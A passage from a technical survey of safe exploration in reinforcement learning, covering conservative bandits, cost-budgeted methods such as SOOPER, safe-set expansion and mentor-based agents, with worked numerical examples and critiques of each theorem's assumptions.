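The paper's headline reduction of about 40% in safety violations matches its results on the two button tasks, when compared with the algorithm that ignores cost. Compared with the conservative critic, the Uncertain Safety Critic mostly improves reward. The conservative critic had the lower cost on the easier button task, and in the first two rows the differences in cost between the two critics are much smaller than the spread of the results. The clearest support for the explanation comes from a map of predicted costs in the driving task, where the error in the slope of the predictions was 0.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic, 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative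 one.

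## Limiting the performance lost while exploring

The bands described so far limit which states the learner visits, which actions it takes or how dangerous those actions are. A designer can instead limit how much reward the learner loses by exploring. The learner may then act very differently from the expert, as long as its total reward never falls too far below what the expert would have received.

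*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea of limiting losses during exploration with a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website. The company suspects that something better exists, but it can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. Ordinary algorithms experiment heavily at first and could lose far more than that.

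This is a *bandit* problem, in which each choice earns a reward but has no effect on later rounds. If μ_0 is the expert's average reward and μ(a_s) is the average reward of the action chosen in round s, the limit is

μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) t μ_0 for every round t

The left side minus the right side is the learner's *budget*. With μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each round of following the expert adds 0.05 to the budget, and each round with an action that earns no reward subtracts 0.45.

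### Nine expert plays for one trial

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, makes each decision in three steps:

1. It computes an upper confidence bound for every action and proposes the action with the highest one.
2. It computes the lowest total reward consistent with the data if it takes that action. Expert plays count at their known average, and all other plays count at their lower confidence bound. An action that the learner has never tried counts as zero.
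3. If this worst-case total meets the limit, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the expert's action.

At the start, the learner has no budget. After m expert plays, it can try a new action only if mμ_0 ≥ (1 − α)(m + 1)μ_0, which simplifies to m ≥ (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.1, it needs nine expert plays. They earn 4.5, exactly the amount required after ten rounds. The expert's reward cancels out, so the wait depends only on α:

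| α | Expert plays before the first trial |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |

The first trial uses up the whole budget, and one result gives little information about the action, so the learner has to play the expert nine more times before the second trial. Suppose the new action has a mean reward of 0.6, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner accepts a 5% chance that its confidence bounds are wrong. If the observed average stays at 0.6, the lower bound rises above zero after 16 trials. Conservative UCB then revalues the earlier trials at the new bound, which frees some of the budget they had used. It needs about 290 expert plays in total before it can take the new action every time, or about 740 if α is 0.05.

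If the new action is worth only 0.3, the learner needs about 244 trials to reject it and about 1,700 expert plays to offset their losses. Ordinary UCB would make the same 244 trials all at once, so the limit spreads the bad trials over time without reducing their number. Spreading them out protects a company's cash flow, but it doesn't change the expected number of wrecks if each trial might wreck a drone.

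The wait also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If a failed trial could give a reward of −100 instead of 0, the learner would need 2,009 expert plays before its first trial. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which action is better, but it cuts the wait at α = 0.1 from nine plays to three, because the limit on lost reward is a fraction of the total reward, which is now larger.

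### The price of safety

Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Conservative UCB meets the limit in every round and has a regret of at most the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ_0)

where n is the number of rounds, K is the number of actions besides the expert's, and L is a term that grows only logarithmically with n. The first part is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the price of safety. It doubles when α is halved, but it hardly grows with time, so it matters less and less over a long run.

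A simpler method would play the expert until the budget could cover everything UCB might lose later. This multiplies the main term by 1/(αμ_0), which is 20 with the numbers above, instead of adding a separate term.

Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the limit must have a regret of at least about K/(52αμ_0) in some problems, even if the limit applies only to the final total.

The upper bound is much too loose to predict how much reward is actually lost. In the paper's test problem, the expert's action is worth 0.5, one alternative is worth 0.6 and three are worth 0.4. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound's safety term is about 5,400, although a learner that always took the worst action would lose only 2,000. In simulations, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Another algorithm, which aimed to meet the limit only at the end of the run, lost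 less reward but broke the limit in early rounds.

The proof assumes that each action's average reward stays fixed. If an adversary could choose the rewards, the loss that the limit adds to Wu and colleagues' bound would grow with 1/(αμ_0)², which is 400 in the example instead of 20. They did not know whether a better algorithm would avoid this. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the limit to problems where the available actions change from round to round. In these problems, rewards are a weighted sum of known features, so trying one action also provides information about similar ones.

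### When actions change the state

In a task with many steps, an action may earn a good reward now but leave the learner in a worse state. Suppose a drone tries a faster route that earns the usual reward but drains its battery. If the expert then takes control, it has to recharge the drone before it can earn any more reward, so following the expert doesn't immediately rebuild the budget.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered several ways to define the limit for such tasks. Comparing each policy's long-run average reward with the expert's ignores what the learner earns before it settles into a routine. Comparing the rewards actually received is too strict, because even the best policy can fall below the limit through bad luck. They settled on the expected total reward of the sequence of policies that the learner has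 used. For a task divided into episodes, this gives

V(π_1) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) k V(π_E) for every episode k

where V is a policy's expected reward in an episode and π_E is the expert.

The algorithms keep a set of models of the environment that are consistent with the data. They find the policy that does best in the most favourable model, then evaluate it in the least favourable one. They add this worst-case value to those of earlier policies and use the new policy if the total still meets the limit on lost performance. Otherwise, they use the expert policy. In episodic tasks, the number of episodes that use the expert policy grows only logarithmically with time.

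CUCRL2, the version for tasks that never reset, may need the expert for a number of steps that grows with the square root of the total number of steps. Its regret still grows at the same rate as that of UCRL2, its unconstrained counterpart. The proof assumes a strong form of ergodicity, in which every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a drone that can be wrecked. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

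They tested the algorithms in three simulated tasks:

- In a small grid with a pit, α was 0.05. An unconstrained learner was below the limit 83% of the time during the first 300 episodes.
- In a maintenance task with 121 states, the expert averaged 0.82 per step and the best policy 0.89. The limit was very strict, with α = 0.001. UCRL2 was below it 53% of the time in the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 never broke the limit.
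- In a stock-ordering task, CUCRL2 met the limit at every α tested, over 100 runs. It followed the expert for longer when α was smaller.

### Testing a candidate policy on old data

Building a set of possible models is practical with 121 states, but not when a robot's state is a list of continuous measurements. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) instead estimate a new policy's reward directly from episodes recorded under other policies, which is called *off-policy evaluation*.

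One method, *importance sampling*, weights each recorded episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policies that produced the data. Suppose the expert has made 700 slow flights that earned 5 each and 300 fast flights that earned 8 each, and a candidate policy would fly fast 60% of the time. Each slow flight gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 and each fast flight a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2. The weighted average of the earnings is 6.8, compared with the expert's average of 5.9. As in the chain rule for KL divergence, the environment's probabilities cancel, so the weights can be computed without a model of the environment.

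Daoudi and colleagues' algorithm, COPTIMIST, proposes the policy with the highest estimate plus an error margin. It then subtracts the error margin from each estimate, adds up the results for this policy and all the earlier ones, and uses the expert policy instead if the sum is below the limit. The added regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the candidate differs greatly from past policies. If the candidate almost always takes a route that appears in only three of 1,000 recorded flights, its estimate depends on those three flights. The theorem therefore assumes a bound on how far any candidate's distribution over episodes can diverge from the average of the earlier policies' distributions. So the learner has to stay fairly close to known behaviour for the check to work, even though the designer limits only results.

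COPTIMIST never broke the limit in a grid task or in a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The hill test was lenient, with α = 0.5, and Daoudi and colleagues capped the error margins because the theoretical ones made the learner too cautious. With other caps, COPTIMIST took more than 5,000 iterations to reach the best policy. Capping the margins removes the guarantee, so the hill result is only experimental.

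For larger tasks, Daoudi and colleagues train five neural networks on different samples of the data to predict a candidate's total reward. To get a cautious estimate, the program subtracts λ times the standard deviation of their predictions from the average. Suppose the networks predict 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, and the learner has to earn at least 80. The standard deviation is about 7, so the candidate passes with λ = 1, where the cautious estimate is 93, but fails with λ = 5, where it is 65. They used λ = 5 for a simulated running cheetah and λ = 1 for a hopping robot, which needed more exploration to learn.

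With α = 0.2, this version stayed within the limit "most of the time" over three runs of each task. The networks tended to overestimate rewards even after the subtraction, so the researchers had to check candidates against a stricter limit than the one they wanted to enforce.

### Comparisons instead of scores

People often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to score each one. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the performance limit to such comparisons, which developers also use to train language models. In 2025, the same researchers extended the version with numerical rewards to Thompson sampling and more general reward functions.

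Comparisons show only how much better one option is than another, so the learner can't calculate the worst-case total reward that the earlier algorithms rely on. Deb and colleagues prove that simply reusing an earlier safety test can make the learner lose reward at a constant rate forever. They therefore score each option by the probability, at most one half, that a person would prefer it to the best one available. The running total of the better option's score from each pair must stay above 1 − α times the total for the expert's options.

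When the algorithm falls back on the expert, it pairs the expert's option with a promising one that it is still uncertain about. Comparing the expert's option with itself would give a random result and teach the learner nothing, whereas this pairing lets it keep collecting useful data while it rebuilds its budget. In the bound for the simpler of the two algorithms, the extra loss from the safety constraint doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it does grow with 1/α², so halving α could quadruple it.

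Deb and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds on each of 50 simulated problems of two types. The ratios below compare the learner's total score with the expert's at the worst point of the run, averaged over the 50 problems. Regret is relative to the same kind of learner without a limit:

| Type of problem | Required ratio | Lowest ratio, no limit | Lowest ratio, with limit | Regret with limit | Regret of always using the expert |
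|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 1.39 times | 4.9 times |
| General | 0.98 | 0.862 | 1.014 | 2.69 times | 6.6 times |

The unrestricted learners were below the limit for roughly the first 100 rounds in the linear problems and the first 190 in the general ones. Averages over 50 problems can hide individual runs that broke the limit. The researchers also tuned the algorithms, and in the linear problems they multiplied the width of the confidence bounds by 0.05, so the theorem doesn't cover the learner they tested there.

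Only the better option in each pair counts toward the limit, so a chatbot could show a harmful answer beside the expert's answer and still meet it. Showing a bad option may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not when a user might follow a harmful answer.

### What a good record can pay for

A limit on total reward lets the learner build up a budget and use it all at once. With an expert reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, 10,000 expert landings build a budget of 500, enough for 1,111 landings in a row that earn nothing. If the learner made those 10,000 landings with an action worth 0.6 instead, it could then make 3,333 landings in a row that earn nothing, so the limit permits more damage when the learner's record is better.

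In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) object that a limit on cumulative loss doesn't guarantee performance in any single episode. A robot learning to walk could do well in early episodes, then damage itself in a later one without exceeding the limit. They instead require the expected reward to stay above a fixed floor in every episode, so good performance in earlier episodes can't make up for a loss in a later one.

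The StepMix algorithm follows the expert policy for the first part of each episode and an optimistic policy for the rest. The expert's part shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose the reward floor is 2.2, and the worst-case reward is 2.4 if the expert controls the first two steps but 2.0 if it controls only the first. StepMix then uses either policy with equal probability to choose the second action, which makes the worst-case reward exactly 2.2.

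The stricter limit can add more regret. Let κ be the gap between the expert's reward and the floor, and Δ the gap between the best policy's reward and the expert's. According to Li and colleagues' comparison of regret bounds, the regret added by the safety requirement grows with Δ/κ² under their stricter limit and with Δ/(κ(κ + Δ)) under a limit on the running total. If κ is 0.1 and Δ is 0.4, the first expression is five times the second. In small random problems, StepMix stayed above the floor and still reached the best policy, while an unconstrained learner fell below the floor in early episodes.

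Newer work restricts savings in other ways. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the fraction 1 − α to every round separately. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) lets the total loss relative to the expert grow only logarithmically with time. With an allowance of 10 ln t, for example, the learner could be about 92 behind the expert after 10,000 rounds, compared with 500 under the 10% limit.

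These limits all apply to expected reward, so they can allow a disaster if it is rare enough. Suppose the expert's flights always earn 100. Another policy earns 110 in 95% of its flights but crashes and earns nothing in the other 5%. It averages 104.5, so it meets even a limit that applies to every episode, without using any saved budget.

*SHPRR* (2026) limits the loss calculated from the rewards the learner actually receives, and checks it after every trial. The limit applies even when the losses are due to bad luck. However, good results still replenish the budget, and a crash that earns no reward would fit within a budget of 100.

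A limit on average performance can still allow rare crashes, even if each crash carries a large penalty. If a crash earned −1,000, a policy that crashes once in 1,000 flights and otherwise earns 110 per flight would still average about 109 and meet the limit. To limit crashes themselves, a designer has to give them a separate cost budget.

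## Optimistic planning with a conservative fallback policy

A separate cost budget limits crashes, but the learner still has to decide how to explore within it. Wendl and colleagues built SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) to do this around an expert policy. The learner plans in a simulator that rewards it for trying unfamiliar actions. In the real system, SOOPER treats unfamiliar actions as costly and hands control to the expert policy before the budget runs out.

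### A model with error bars

SOOPER fits a model of the *dynamics*, the rule that produces the next state from the current state and action. The true rule is an unknown function f plus random noise. After n episodes, the model supplies a best prediction μ_n(s, a) and an epistemic uncertainty σ_n(s, a), and the program considers every function within the error bars possible:

|f(s, a) − μ_n(s, a)| ≤ β_n σ_n(s, a)

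If the model predicts that full throttle will take a drone to 12 m/s, with an uncertainty of 0.5 m/s and β_n = 2, any speed from 11 to 13 m/s is possible. More data narrows the range.

A fully cautious program would find the worst function in this range and calculate the expert's cost under it. That search is intractable, so SOOPER uses the best prediction and adds a surcharge for uncertainty at every step:

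Q_c(s, a) = E [ Σ_t γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + λ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ]

Q_c is a cautious estimate of the cost when the learner chooses the first action, a, and the expert chooses all the later ones. Wendl and colleagues prove that Q_c is at least as high as the worst-case cost if the weight λ is large enough.

### When the expert takes over

At step t of a real episode, the learner proposes an action, and the program allows it only if

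(cost so far) + γ^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d

where d is the budget. Otherwise the expert acts. The safety proof assumes that the expert then keeps control for the rest of the episode.

Suppose a drone may incur an expected cost of up to 5 per flight, with a cost of 1 each time it brushes a branch. The numbers in this example are invented and ignore discounting:

| Step | Cost so far | Predicted cost of this action, then the expert | Surcharge for uncertainty | Total | In control |
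|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Learner |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Learner |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | Learner |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | Expert |

The drone brushes a branch during step 2. At step 4, the learner proposes a shortcut between two buildings. The predicted cost is no higher than before, but the model's predictions about the air there are uncertain, and the penalty for that uncertainty raises the total above the limit of 5. The expert therefore flies the drone home by the long route.

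The expert can do this within the budget because the check at step 3 already included the cost of the expert taking over at step 4, and the total was 4.5. Every action that passes the check leaves the expert able to finish the episode within the budget, on average over the random noise. If the first action fails, the expert flies the whole episode, which is safe by assumption.

The recorded flight then improves the model. Suppose it lowers the surcharge for the shortcut from 3.0 to 2.0 because the nearby air behaved predictably. The total at step 4 falls to 4.5, and the learner may take the shortcut on the next flight. The learner can now carry out more policies with the same budget and expert.

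Each episode has its own budget, so a long run of clean flights doesn't pay for a bad one later.

### Why simulated episodes end at the handover

The learner trains on flights that the model generates, where a crash does no damage. If these flights ignored the switching rule, the learner would train for conditions it never meets on real flights. For example, if the simulated shortcut earned 50 in total, the learner would choose it every time, and the expert would take over at step 4 of every real flight.

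SOOPER therefore ends a simulated episode wherever the real program would call the expert. The learner then receives a final reward equal to the lowest total the expert could plausibly earn from that state. If the drone has earned 6 by step 4 and the expert would earn at least 20 more, attempting the shortcut is worth 26. The learner instead picks a route that earns 34 without triggering the expert.

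SAILR, the method that intervenes when an action adds too much risk, also ends the learner's record at the handover, but with a fixed penalty that the designer must choose. SOOPER's final reward reflects what the expert would achieve. If every route that avoids a handover earned only 22, the learner would do better to attempt the shortcut and let the expert finish.

This design also removes the constraint from the training problem. The learner only has to maximize reward in a modified simulator, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can do. The whole procedure repeats four steps:

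1. Run a real episode under the switching rule and record it.
2. Refit the model to all the data so far.
3. Recalculate the expert's cautious cost estimate and its lowest plausible reward.
4. Train the learner in the simulator, with a bonus for uncertainty.

### One bonus for two purposes

In step 4 the learner maximizes

E [ Σ_t γ^t ( r̃(s_t, a_t) + (λ_explore + λ_expand) ‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ]

where r̃ is the reward in the modified simulator. The first weight, λ_explore, is ordinary optimism about reward.

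The second weight, λ_expand, is needed because a learner that is optimistic only about reward can't find a good policy that the switching rule still forbids. Suppose the drone has two permitted routes. Route A earns 30 with a total uncertainty of 0.1, and route B earns 28 with a total uncertainty of 0.6. With an exploration weight of 2, A scores 30.2 and B scores 29.2, so the learner flies A. But B passes close to the forbidden shortcut, and only data from B would lower the shortcut's surcharge. A learner that only seeks reward never flies B, so the shortcut, which would earn 50, stays forbidden.

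Adding an expansion weight of 3 raises the scores to 30.5 for A and 31.0 for B. The learner flies B until the route is familiar, and by then the shortcut may pass the check. This solves the problem in the earlier landing example, where an optimistic learner could stop trying 7 m/s before it had gathered enough data to be allowed to try 9 m/s.

The same quantity, σ_n, makes rewards uncertain and inflates predicted costs, so a single bonus for collecting data that reduce σ_n can address both problems. However, the bonus also rewards the learner for visiting uncertain states that have no bearing on any better route, so it may waste flights on them.

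### Enlarging the safe set first

Researchers had earlier treated enlarging the safe set as a goal in itself. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, tunes a few settings of a system, such as a controller's gains. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes the algorithm as starting from settings known to be safe and using a Gaussian process to put confidence bounds on the rest.

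To judge an untested setting z, the original version relies on a known limit L on how fast safety can change. If l(x) is the lower bound on a safety score that must stay above zero, then z is safe whenever some safe setting x satisfies

l(x) − L|x − z| ≥ 0

The landing example used the same reasoning, with a limit on how fast the chance of damage could rise with speed.

SafeOpt then identifies two groups of safe settings: *maximizers*, which could still be the best, and *expanders*, which could add new settings to the safe set if tested. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) generalizes the algorithm to several constraints. The algorithm always tests the most uncertain setting in either group, and the safe set provably grows after a finite number of tests if it can grow at all. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses a version without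 the limit L on flying robots.

SafeOpt's selection rule mixes expanding the safe set with seeking reward, although Wendl and colleagues list it among the methods that expand first and seek reward afterwards. According to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a later algorithm, StageOpt, split the two into separate stages.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains why neither expanding the safe region nor searching for the best setting is enough alone. An algorithm that only expands the region keeps testing settings near the border. Even when the border can move no further, the algorithm keeps measuring there until the uncertainty is very low before it turns to the interior. An algorithm that only searches for the best setting expands the region while the best setting might plausibly lie near the border. Once that looks unlikely, it stays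 inside the region for a large number of tests, even if the true safe optimum is still outside.

In tasks with many steps, the learner must also travel to a state to measure it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) adds the requirement that the learner can reach each new state safely and get back, much like Moldovan and Abbeel's rule for the Mars rover. Its learner visits states to enlarge the safe set, not to earn reward.

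*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to continuous states and policies with many parameters, and separates learning into two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, the learner ignores reward and picks the safe policy that passes through the most model uncertainty. It then maximizes reward within the enlarged safe set. A policy counts as safe if its cost stays within the budget under every plausible model, or if it is close enough to a policy that meets this test by a margin.

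They prove that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the final policy is within ε of the best one that the expansion can reach. The number of expansion episodes in the theorem grows with T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length, so doubling T multiplies this number by 64, ignoring slower-growing terms.

The theorem concerns only the final policy, so it does not limit how little reward the learner earns before then. Suppose the best policy earns 100 per episode, the expert earns 50, and a learner that is mapping its surroundings earns 10. After 200 expansion episodes, the learner has earned 18,000 less than the best policy would have, whereas the expert would have earned 10,000 less. Wendl and colleagues also object that the learner has to train a mapping policy that it later discards.

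The experiments in *ActSafe* support the use of uncertainty more clearly than the use of separate stages. On Safety Gym tasks where the robot earned a reward only at the goal, ActSafe did far better than a learner that pursued reward alone. But that learner received almost no reward signal, so it might have failed even without a safety limit. In a pole swing-up task, a learner with an uncertainty bonus also found a useful policy, though ActSafe's was better. The image-based experiments began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which the researchers did not penalize unsafe behaviour.

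### The two theorems and their assumptions

SOOPER's safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at most d in every episode. Here δ bounds the probability that the error bars are wrong. Even if they are right, an unlucky flight can exceed the budget, because the theorem bounds only the expected cost.

The second theorem bounds the regret over N episodes, measured against the best policy that respects the budget:

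R(N) ≤ O( Γ^{7/2} √N )

Γ is the *maximal information gain*, the most information about the dynamics that N episodes could provide. If Γ were constant, a hundred times as many episodes would produce only ten times the total regret, so the average loss per episode would shrink to a tenth. Regret during expansion counts towards this total, so the learner can't ignore reward for long without violating the bound.

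In their proof, Wendl and colleagues split the regret into two parts. The first is the reward that the best policy would lose because the overly cautious program would sometimes interrupt it. The second is the loss from planning with an imperfect model. Each part is at most a multiple of the uncertainty along the learner's path. The bonus sends the learner where uncertainty is high, and the data it gathers there reduce both parts.

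The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- **Noise.** The next state is a fixed function of the state and action, plus independent Gaussian noise.
- **Smoothness.** The dynamics, reward and cost change at limited rates, and the designer knows the limits. The dynamics also belong to a class of functions that a Gaussian process can learn, with a known bound on their complexity.
- **Calibration.** With high probability, the true dynamics lie within the error bars for every state and action, in every episode.
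- **A safe expert.** The expert meets the budget under every model consistent with what the designer knows at the start. Its actions include some Gaussian randomness. In every state, its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy.
- **A margin for the best policy.** The best policy stays strictly below the budget, and it doesn't concentrate all its probability on single actions.
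- **The setting.** Rewards, costs and actions are bounded, the environment resets after each episode, and the planner finds the true maximum of its objective. The main proofs also take the reward and cost functions as known, though an appendix extends them to learned ones.

Γ must also grow more slowly than about N^(1/7), or the regret bound is no longer sublinear. This growth condition holds for very smooth dynamics but may fail for rougher ones.

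The regret bound requires the expert to be at least as safe as the best policy in every state, but safety doesn't. Suppose the expert is safe near the ground but clumsy at height, and the best route flies high. The learner can't climb, because handing control to the expert at that height would exceed the safety budget. SOOPER then converges to the best policy from which the expert can always take over within the budget. An expert that meets the budget at take-off is therefore enough to keep the learner safe, but the learner may never find the best route.

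The constants in the proof are far too large to use. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step, four state variables, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, the proof requires an uncertainty penalty with weight λ = 5,940. A single step with an uncertainty of 0.01 would then add 59 to the predicted cost, more than twice Safety Gym's usual budget of 25, so the expert would take over immediately.

The expansion weight is worse because it contains a bound on how much more likely the best policy is than the expert to take any given action. For one control between −1 and 1 and an expert whose actions have a standard deviation of 0.2, that bound is at least 10²¹. The theorem shows that regret eventually grows slowly, but it can't be used to predict how many flights a drone would need.

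### From the proof to neural networks

In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with several neural networks that they train on the same data, and use the spread of the predictions as σ_n. The program differs from the idealized algorithm in several other ways:

| | Idealized algorithm | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars | Contain the true dynamics with probability 1 − δ | Spread of network predictions, with no guarantee |
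| Weights on uncertainty | Formulas from the proof | Practical values |
| Planning | Exact maximum | A fixed number of training updates |
| Reward and cost | Known in the main proofs | Learned from data |
| Cost in an episode | Discounted expectation | Undiscounted average, usually over 128 runs |

The method depends most on its error bars. If the networks in the invented flight gave error bars that were too small for the shortcut, as Rudner and colleagues' networks did on inputs far from their data, the surcharge at step 4 might be 0.5 instead of 3.0. The total would then be 3.0, and the learner would fly between the buildings. Wendl and colleagues report that the spread was a reliable measure in practice, but they observed this only on their own tasks.

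### Simulated tasks and a real car

The main experiments tested whether an expert trained in one simulator stays safe in another. Wendl and colleagues trained experts for five tasks, including pole-balancing, walking and navigation among obstacles. They then changed the dynamics, for example by altering the length of the pole or the strength of the motors. For a simulated racing car, the training model left out the interaction between tyres and ground. The competing methods, SAILR and two standard constrained algorithms, all started from the same expert and were run five times each.

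SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks. In each task, its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the budget. The comparison did not include ActSafe, so the results don't show how much reward SOOPER saves by avoiding a separate expansion stage.

In another test, the learner had to swing up a pole using only small greyscale images, while keeping the cart between two lines. It modelled the dynamics of a compressed version of the images, produced by a network trained with the expert. SOOPER came close to the best possible reward, and Wendl and colleagues report on their project page that it was the only method compared that stayed within the limit throughout.

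They also trained an expert without a simulator, from 2 million recorded steps of a Safety Gym navigation task. SOOPER improved on this expert, stayed within the budget and outperformed the other methods.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that received commands 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked it. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the collision speed quadrupled the cost. The expert came from a physics simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER's final reward was about twice the expert's, and the measured cost stayed within the constraint throughout training. A second set of five runs began with an expert trained on about ten minutes of real driving and had similar results.

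This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but it comes from one small car doing one task, with a kind of accident that the car survives. Five runs are too few to show that serious failures are rare.

### Removing one part at a time

Ending simulated episodes at the handover was essential. In pole-balancing and car racing, the learner otherwise continued to incur high costs and did not reach the best safe performance, because training gave no signal that its plans would trigger the expert. When episodes did end at the handover, the number of handovers fell as training went on.

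Besides keeping the learner safe, the expert helped it learn. Wendl and colleagues made the goal in a navigation task harder to find by halving its size. Learners that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, even with an expert as the fallback. A learner that started as a copy of the expert but used a simple braking rule as its fallback stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, because stopping gives the learner less useful data than driving on towards the goal.

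SOOPER reached the same good performance within the budget with each of three experts, which differed in caution and starting reward. It also remained safe and lost little reward when the noise broke the Gaussian assumption, with random errors of up to 0.25 added to controls that range from −1 to 1.

The two weights on uncertainty behaved as the theory suggests. A larger penalty made the learner respect the constraint more consistently, and a smaller one let it collect more reward. When the bonus was too small, the learner failed to enlarge the safe set, and when it was too large, the learner explored too much and collected less reward. An intermediate bonus gave the lowest regret, though the choice mattered less in longer runs.

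Wendl and colleagues also kept the switching rule but trained the learner with an ordinary constrained algorithm in the simulator. This version has the same safety guarantee but no guarantee of reaching the best policy. It learned more slowly and earned less reward in every task.

### Exploration as a requirement

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that finding the right bonus for SOOPER by trial and error on a real robot loses reward with each wrong guess. Their paper, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shares several authors with SOOPER and ActSafe. They add that the penalties in both of those methods can make the learner too cautious.

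Their algorithm drops the bonus and requires each policy to encounter at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest estimated reward already does so, the learner follows it. Exploration stops once no safe policy meets the requirement. To ensure safety, the algorithm samples several possible models and requires the policy to be safe in all of them, instead of adding a surcharge.

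On a pendulum task, this learner reached a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes on pure exploration. This supports the claim that a separate expansion stage wastes reward, but the evidence comes from a single simple task. The learner also improved a real car's driving over three runs while staying within the cost limit.

The guarantee again requires far more sampled models than the experiments used. For four state variables, a complexity bound of 3 and a 5% chance of failure, the minimum is 197 million, though Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer were enough in practice. The designer must still choose how much uncertainty to require, and in the pendulum task a stricter requirement than the theory suggests may have led to faster learning.

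## Asking the expert when mistakes cannot be undone

SOOPER can evaluate an untried action because its designer knows how fast the dynamics can change. Without such knowledge, a learner may only be able to discover that an action is fatal by taking it. In several papers, an expert policy called a *mentor* therefore does the exploring. The mentor can be a person or a trusted program, and the learner decides when to hand over control.

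### Why a learner has to try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that act in one long run without resets. The environment may follow any rule that a computer could simulate, including one that depends on everything that has happened so far. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the reward it can expect from its current position approaches the best reward possible from that position. This is a weak demand, since even a drone at the bottom of a lake meets it if no policy could do any better from there.

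Even so, the requirement is dangerous. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent often stands at the edge of a cliff. It has jumped three times, survived by luck, and never jumps again.

1. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the fourth jump, after which the agent receives the highest possible reward forever.
2. The agent never makes the fourth jump, so it gets the same data in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
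3. In the second environment, jumping would be worth the maximum every time the agent stood at the edge, yet the agent keeps settling for less. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument works for any number of jumps and for any plan that a program can describe. The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often from every recognizable situation that keeps coming up. If one of those plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99^n, which falls below 1% after 459 attempts.

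The proof assumes that the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. The conclusion applies to any event, not only destruction. Either the event happens or the agent eventually loses every recognizable opportunity to cause it. An agent that escapes destruction this way has usually lost most of its other abilities too, which is why the title includes "incapacitated". A similar theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time.

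The most important condition is that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. The Mars rover could explore safely because its designers assumed that neighbouring patches of ground are similar, which rules out worlds where the fourth jump leads to paradise. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but was bothered that he could never find out.

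An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns 50% probability to that date never coming and spreads the other 50% over possible dates, including 25% on the first step. With a discount of 0.9 and values scaled to between 0 and 1, trying B once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from always choosing A. But if B fails at step 100, the agent's belief that B will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent chooses A forever. It may miss B's higher reward, but Cohen and colleagues regard its decision as reasonable.

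A mentor can provide knowledge that the agent could not gather safely. For example, a pilot who already knows not to dive at the ground can demonstrate useful manoeuvres, so the agent doesn't have to test the bad ones. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act, and it calls the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of a call approaches zero, while Mentee's performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

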